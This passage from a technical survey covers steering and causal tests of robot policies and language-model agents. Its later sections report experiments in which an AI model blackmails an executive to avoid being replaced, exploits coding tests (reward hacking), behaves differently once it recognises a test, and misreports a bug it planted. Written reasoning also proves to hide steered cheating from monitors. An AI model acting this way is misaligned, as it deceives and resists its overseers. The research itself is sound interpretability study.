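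*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports a closely related test on π0.5 and two other VLAs. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The test patches in activations from a second run, in which the fruits are swapped and the instruction asks for the banana. The target is on the left in both runs. If the patched activations represent a location, the hand should go left. If they represent the requested object, it should go right, where the banana is in the first run.

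Patching the word for the object in early layers sent the hand right, but patching the backbone's input to the action expert moved the predicted path at most 2.2% of the way to the other object's path. That input can still affect the path. When the target's location did differ between the runs, patching it at three neighbouring layers moved π0.5's path over 70% of the way.

So the same policy represents the object early and its location later, and the backbone works out the location from the current scene. We would expect late activations to specify a place in a policy that finds objects by sight, since the hand has to move to a particular place. The tests cover only the first predicted chunk of an episode, with 13 pairs of objects and two locations.

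### Seeing the object and reaching elsewhere

Some policies do return to remembered places without any edit. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs went almost exclusively to the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

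They then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect π0.5's actions. In the first, information passes from the instruction to the image tokens and then to the action tokens. In the second, it passes directly from the instruction to the action tokens. By a stricter count, the unedited policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. Damage alone would be unlikely to make the policy better at finding objects. With the objects in their usual places, the policy still succeeded in 199 of 200 reaches when the direct route was blocked.

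π0.5 therefore both locates the named object and remembers where it usually is, and the memory usually wins. Zhang and colleagues changed the balance by adjusting each step of the action expert:

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

Here $v_g$ is the change in $v$ that disappears when image tokens can't attend to the object names, and $v_d$ is the change that disappears when the direct route is blocked. On the object tasks of *LIBERO-PRO*, the share of moved objects that π0.5 reached rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the strengths on 11 tasks, using starting states that also appear in the evaluation, which may slightly inflate the result.

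Distance matters as well. In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved objects and left their old positions empty.

| Distance moved | π0.5 reaches the object | π0.5 completes the task | OpenVLA-OFT reaches the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 20 cm | 100% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| 20 to 30 cm | 55% | 57.5% | 2.5% |
| over 30 cm | 24% | 6.0% | 0.0% |

The idea of a movement tied to fixed places fits OpenVLA-OFT well, but not π0.5 after small moves. In those cases, π0.5 always reached the object, then failed about half the tasks for some other reason.

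Researchers also disagree about what selects the movement. Grant and colleagues argue that the scene does, and that language matters only when the scene leaves the task unclear. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.0% of the object tasks, while π0.5 completed 31.6% of them and 5.8% of tasks in which one scene allows several goals. Zhang and colleagues kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT went to the place for the scene's original task, which fits Grant and colleagues' account, but π0.5 mostly went to the training position of the newly requested object.

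However, Grant and colleagues report that changing the object's name had no significant effect on where π0.5's hand ended up. This is a weak test for the object tasks, because they all end at the same basket. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, also found that language affects π0.5. Synonyms and the names of absent objects had little effect on its action expert, but an empty instruction or swapping words such as "left" and "right" had a strong effect. They measured how far predictions moved from a recorded demonstration, which shows that the words influence the policy but not that it understands them.

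*VLA-Trace* (2026) also provides evidence against pure replay. Replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's average success by 76.45 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 60.25. A policy that used the scene only to pick a stored movement could often succeed without seeing the target, unless it needed the target to identify the scene.

Training can reduce the dependence on object position. The policy in *RageVLA* (2026) learned from scenes with every object and fixture at a random position and orientation, and its performance fell far more slowly than π0.5's as objects moved further away. Grant and colleagues reduced the number of demonstrations but did not vary object positions in this way, so their experiment does not address this explanation.

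### What averaging removes

Replacing a state can also make a policy fail even when the replacement looks accurate. Grant and colleagues trained one SAE on π0.5's action expert to reconstruct each of the 50 action tokens separately, and another to reconstruct their average. They wrote the second SAE's output into all 50 positions. Average success was 89.9% without an SAE, 81.3% with separate tokens and 3.3% with averaged ones, even though the reconstruction explained over 95% of the variance.

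To see how both can be true, write the activation of token $s$ as

$$h_s = \bar h + d_s,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average over the chunk and the differences $d_s$ sum to zero. An SAE trained on averages can reconstruct $\bar h$ perfectly, but writing $\bar h$ into every position still deletes every $d_s$. Suppose two tokens have activations $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$, and the second number moves the hand right or left. Both become $(5, 0)$, and the hand stays still. A variance score computed on the averages would not register the loss.

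A high score on the full activations would not be enough either, because explained variance doesn't measure how much each direction affects the action. If one direction has 99% of the variance but no effect on the action, and another has 1% but determines when the gripper closes, an SAE can score 99% by reconstructing only the first. The robot would then never close its gripper. Small errors can also build up over a rollout. The OpenVLA reconstruction failed less severely, explaining 99.5% of the variance but halving the success rate.

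The effect of averaging varied between policies:

| Policy | No SAE | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Grant and colleagues attribute this to architecture, since some policies may keep nearly the same activation at every action token. But their account of the X-VLA and GR00T rows is inconsistent. They describe all the averaged results as full replacements, yet elsewhere they write that these two policies tolerate averaging only with residual write-back, the method Jin and colleagues used, which adds just the SAE's edit to the original activation. The first description also fits poorly with their separate single-layer tests, in which full replacement left X-VLA with 3.3% success, GR00T with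 2.0% and OpenVLA-OFT with 0%. Residual write-back raised those rates to 100%, 82.0% and 73.3%, respectively. Grant and colleagues did not try this method with averaged features on π0.5.

Residual write-back leaves the activation exactly as it was when no features are edited, however poor the SAE is. A high success rate with this method therefore shows that an edit did little damage, but not that the SAE's features contain the information the policy needs to act.

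## Language-model agents: directions for traits and motives

The robot policies in the last two sections began as language models but output movements. Many other agents keep the text output and act through it. A program around the model gives it tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a command line. When the model writes a correctly formatted request, known as a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. If $x_t$ is the text at step $t$, $y_t$ is what the model writes and $o_t$ is the tool's output, then

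$$x_{t+1} = (x_t,\; y_t,\; o_t).$$

A language-model agent reads all of this before it writes the next step, including the reasons it gave for its earlier actions. The maze agent saw only where its moves had taken it.

Researchers have looked inside language models for directions that represent traits, such as flattery, and states that could act as motives, such as desperation. They have to take the labels for these from text, because neither has a location on a screen or a reading in a simulator.

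### Directions from contrasting prompts

The usual method needs two sets of texts, $D_+$ with the trait and $D_-$ without it. A researcher records a layer's activations $h(x)$ on both sets and subtracts the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

Adding $\alpha v$ while the model runs should then strengthen the trait, and subtracting $\alpha v$ should weaken it. The maze agent's cheese vector was an early version of this method that used a single pair of images.

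The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common and keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. Suppose the activations have one entry for flattery, one for length and one for topic. If the flattering answers average $(2, 4, 0)$ and the plain ones $(0, 1, 0)$, then $v = (2, 3, 0)$, and steering along $v$ changes an answer's length more than its flattery.

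Persona vectors automate this method for character traits. The procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced, or use it to monitor the trait. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard personality model, and combined them by addition. Traits like these often show up in the tone of an answer, so experiments that record a decision are more informative about agents.

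### Choosing a tool

An agent's choice of tool is unusually easy to measure. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averages a model's activations over a few example requests for each tool, then steers along the difference between two tools' averages. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of the tool pairs held out for testing, depending on the model. Steering was less reliable with real tools from the benchmarks τ-bench and ToolBench.

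In the last layer, a tool vector could work just by raising the score of the tool's name. The researchers therefore compared the tool vectors, layer by layer, with directions that only raise that score. They concluded that the tool vectors capture part of the choice of tool before the last layer.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reviews similar experiments and notes that the arguments in the call also change to fit the new tool. This is weaker evidence of a deeper change than it looks, because the model writes the tool's name first and can then use that name to fill in suitable arguments, even if steering affected nothing else. The review also points out that these tests simplify the problem by measuring only whether the model calls a tool or which of two tools it picks.

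*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a negative result on controlling an agent's actions. A nonlinear probe used activations from the last 12 or fewer tokens of the agent's reasoning to predict how settled its choice of action was, with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a length-based baseline. But when the researchers added a direction associated with a particular action to the same activations, the agent switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of equal size.

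Skipping part of one layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, so the researchers could change the agent's decision but could not steer it toward the intended action. They had no direction known to work in this model, so they could not use one to check that the test could detect successful steering. Even a written instruction to disregard the reasoning moved the agent to the intended action in only 1.0% of cases.

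### Desperation and calm

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the matching stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

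The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentions taking Tylenol, activations along some of the vectors change with the dose. They also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so they represent the idea of an emotion in the current passage. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not imply the model feels anything.

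In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. They then added an emotion vector to the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would mean the model picks an activity about 77% of the time instead of 50%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's natural activity had predicted the model's preferences.

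These are preferences about hypothetical activities. The edit may also change how the model understands an activity rather than how much it favours that activity. The same ambiguity between belief and desire arises with the maze agent's cheese channels.

Two further experiments measured the model's behavior as an agent. In the first, it works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. In the second, it has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. It can say so or exploit a weakness in the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. The table shows results for one version of the email scenario and one coding task. A strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation vector in that layer.

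| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmails the executive | Exploits the tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 30% |
| towards desperate | 72% | 100% |
| away from calm | 66% | 100% |
| towards calm | 0% | 0% |
| away from desperate | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the model reward-hacked about 5% of the time when desperation was strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time when it was strongly increased. Damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because the two edits had opposite effects. The blackmail tests used an earlier snapshot of the model because the finished one recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed.

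Other emotion vectors, used as comparisons, also affected blackmail. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced it, so a reduction is weak evidence of an effect specific to calm. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the agent then expressed few moral doubts. Desperation is therefore one of several influences on this decision, as Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge.

The blackmail rate can also be misleading, because it can fall without the agent's behavior improving. When the agent was steered with "angry", the rate peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then fell, because the more strongly steered agent told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result.

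### Words the model is ready to say

Difference-of-means directions depend on which examples a researcher collects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive directions from the network itself, one for each token in its vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation in layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same position $t$ and at later positions $t'$:

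$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix $W_U$, which converts final activations into token scores, gives a vector $v_c$ for each token $c$. An activation with a large component along $v_c$ makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be formed by adding a few of these vectors, usually at most 25.

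To test whether the model uses a word's direction, they exchange it for another. They take two vectors, $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, read the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$ (with $V^\dagger$ the pseudoinverse), swap the two numbers and write them back:

$$h' = h + V(\operatorname{swap}(c) - c)$$

Swapping "spider" and "ant" in an activation that has 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant" leaves it with 0.1 of "spider" and 0.9 of "ant", and everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, although neither "spider" nor "ant" appeared in the text. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps led Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that fits the new word in 70% of cases.

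The swap also changed a simple decision. Two prompts listed past choices between A and B, with the latest choice described as having made the model happy in one prompt and sad in the other. Both included an instruction to consider whether to repeat that choice or switch. Exchanging the "repeat" and "switch" directions between the prompts reversed the model's choice in both.

To check whether these directions matter more than others, Gurnee and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for the intermediate steps and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. They compare the J-space to the global workspace,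 a proposed store in the human brain whose contents are available to many processes at once, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

In the test most relevant to agents, Gurnee and colleagues used the blackmail scenario and removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" throughout the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. So recognising the test had restrained the model in some runs, but in most runs the edited model still declined and gave ethical reasons. The main comparison is with an unedited model, so an equal ablation of directions for unrelated words would help rule out a general effect of the edit.

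They also changed the J-space through training. They cut off agent transcripts from Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it only on an answer that applied ethical principles to the task. They then tested it without the question. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug, had planted one itself and now had to summarise its progress. A score of 0 means the agent admits this in its summary, and 1 means it presents the bug as real.

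| Model | Average dishonesty | After removing 176 ethics-related word directions |
|---|---|---|
| before reflection training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| after reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Removing the directions reversed most of the improvement. Removing them from the untrained model left its score unchanged, which is a useful control, although the directions may have been less active in that model to begin with. On a second benchmark, where the model's instructions contain a hidden order to deceive users, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it only to 0.23.

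### One trained vector per layer

Reinforcement learning can also produce steering vectors without contrasting texts. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the output of a layer in a language model and trained only that vector on maths problems. Poupart and colleagues used the same kind of gradient to steer their route-choosing agent, but they averaged it once, whereas this training applies it repeatedly. The baseline here is the average reward over several answers to the same problem. Earlier work by Sinii and others had found that training one such vector in every layer can match the performance of retraining all the weights.

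A single vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap between the original and the fully trained model. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the end of each prompt, without any steering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. So most of the gain came from a better opening, which helped the model use abilities it already had. The vector in the second-to-last layer worked partly through the last feed-forward block. It also made the model favour words that describe a process, such as "calculations" instead of "solution".

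Accuracy alone can mislead researchers about what a steering vector represents. Comparing this vector with a one-word change to the prompt explains most of its effect much more simply, but someone who saw only the accuracy might have called it a direction for careful reasoning.

### When a direction stops working

Vectors trained for the same purpose in different layers can differ greatly. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained in many layers gave similar accuracy, but the change that an early vector caused in a later layer was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors in layers 14 and 15, each constrained to be perpendicular to that layer's original vector, and neither performed as well as the original. Vectors in different layers can therefore produce similar results through different mechanisms, but this test provides no evidence that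 directions within a layer are interchangeable.

Vectors also transfer unevenly between models. If the gain from a model's own vectors is set to 1, vectors from the 1.5-billion-parameter base Qwen model produced a gain of 0.94 in the instruction-tuned version. At 7 billion parameters, the same transfer produced a gain of 0.55, and vectors from the maths version made the instruction-tuned version worse (−0.34).

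Within one model, directions may work for some concepts and fail for others. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for facts about them. The answer expected after the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words poorly. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original word's direction was only weakly active, so there was little to swap.

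A direction that works may still have unwanted effects. Adding the calm vector reduced blackmail and reward hacking, but in another test it made the model more likely to agree with users' false claims. Subtracting it reduced this sycophancy but made the answers harsher. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) describes methods that steer only when they detect signs of the unwanted behaviour in the activations. This limits side effects on other tasks, but doesn't help when a single answer needs to be both calm and firm.

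Some factors also lie on a curve, as in the earlier example of a gripper's angle. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* uses the days of the week as an example, which form a rough circle in the activations of Llama-3.1 8B. A straight path from Monday to Friday passes near the centre of this circle, where no day lies.

The company fits a curve through the activations for the seven days and moves along it instead of along a straight line. The model's prediction then passes through each day in order from Monday to Friday, while a straight path produces words that aren't days. The researchers also started from the output, searching for edits that make it move smoothly from day to day, and these edits traced a similar curve in the activations.

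Goodfire reports the same pattern for months, letters and ages, and for a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. All of these have a known order, so a researcher can collect examples along the way and fit the curve. The intermediate values are less clear for a trait such as honesty. The experiments with desperation and calm used straight directions. Blackmail rose and then fell as the anger edit grew stronger, but this is not enough to indicate a curve, because the stronger edit appears, from the transcripts, to have disrupted the agent's planning.

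### Saying one thing and doing another

When an agent writes down its reasoning, researchers can measure both what it writes and what it does, and an edit can change one without the other. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said a passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages in various languages, the swap changed nearly all the answers about the language but hardly affected the continuations.

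The word's direction therefore controlled what the model reported and inferred, while another route kept its writing in the right language. A direction for a motive could work the same way, so an edit that makes an agent write that it values honesty doesn't by itself show that the agent will choose an honest action.

The reverse happened in the coding tasks. Steering towards desperation increased reward hacking, but the example transcript shows no emotion, just a methodical search for a formula that passes the tests. Subtracting calm also increased reward hacking, but it filled the text with capital letters and exclamations. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have missed the steering towards desperation, though they would have noticed the subtraction of calm.

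Unedited models can also contain internal signs of a conflict that doesn't appear in their output. When Gurnee and colleagues forced an answer to begin with the option the model had earlier rejected, the direction for "BUT" became strongly active, but the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. This is only a correlation, since they did not remove the "BUT" direction here to see what would change.

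### A nudge early in a long task

Steering a language-model agent for a few steps can affect its later behaviour, because whatever the agent writes remains in its input. A push to a vehicle fades if its policy steers back towards the middle of the lane, but an agent's text has no such correction built in. Suppose an unsteered agent has a 2% chance at each of 20 steps of writing down a way to cheat, and carries it out once it is written. The chance that it cheats is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. If steering raises the chance per step to 6%, the total becomes 71%. Steering for only the first five steps still raises the total to 46%, and any idea written during those steps remains in the input after the steering ends.

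In the "To" experiment, one word at the start improved the whole solution, which shows how much text alone can do. Written steps can also replace information inside the network. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, accuracy on school maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its working than if it had to answer directly.

An early edit can also affect later output without any text to carry its effect forward. A transformer keeps its activations from earlier positions and can use them at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" only while the model processed a user's message asking whether it could detect an implanted thought. The model did not mention lightning until the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. Across many such concepts, it named the right one in most trials.

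To separate the two routes, a researcher could steer an agent for a few steps, then have the unedited model reread the whole text. Any effect that remains must come from the text, and the rest from the stored activations. Sofroniew and colleagues steered throughout the blackmail scenario, so those results do not show how long the effect of a brief edit would last. They also found no emotion vector that stays active as a lasting mood. The vectors follow the current passage, although the model can look back at earlier passages.

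Few of the causal tests follow an agent through a long task:

| Factor | Decision measured | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|
| choice of tool | which tool the model calls | mostly a single call |
| desperation and calm | whether the agent blackmails | a set of emails and the agent's response |
| desperation and calm | whether it exploits the tests | several attempts at one coding task |
| recognising a test | whether it blackmails | a set of emails and the agent's response |
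| ethical principles | whether a summary is honest | a long transcript, but only one new report |
| trained reasoning vectors | whether a maths answer is correct | one chain of reasoning, without tools |

The coding tasks come closest because the agent runs its code, reads the failures and tries again with the same edit in place. The honesty test used a long transcript that was already written, so training could affect the final report but not whether the agent planted the bug.

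*RealControlBench* (2026) compares short and long tests more directly. A model has to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline because no suitable tool exists. Researchers build steering vectors from a separate set of examples and use the same vectors in two tracks. The first track has 3,109 single decisions, with a scripted reply when the model needs more information or another tool. In the second, the agent runs tools in an environment that keeps its state, so an early decision changes the situation in which later ones are made.
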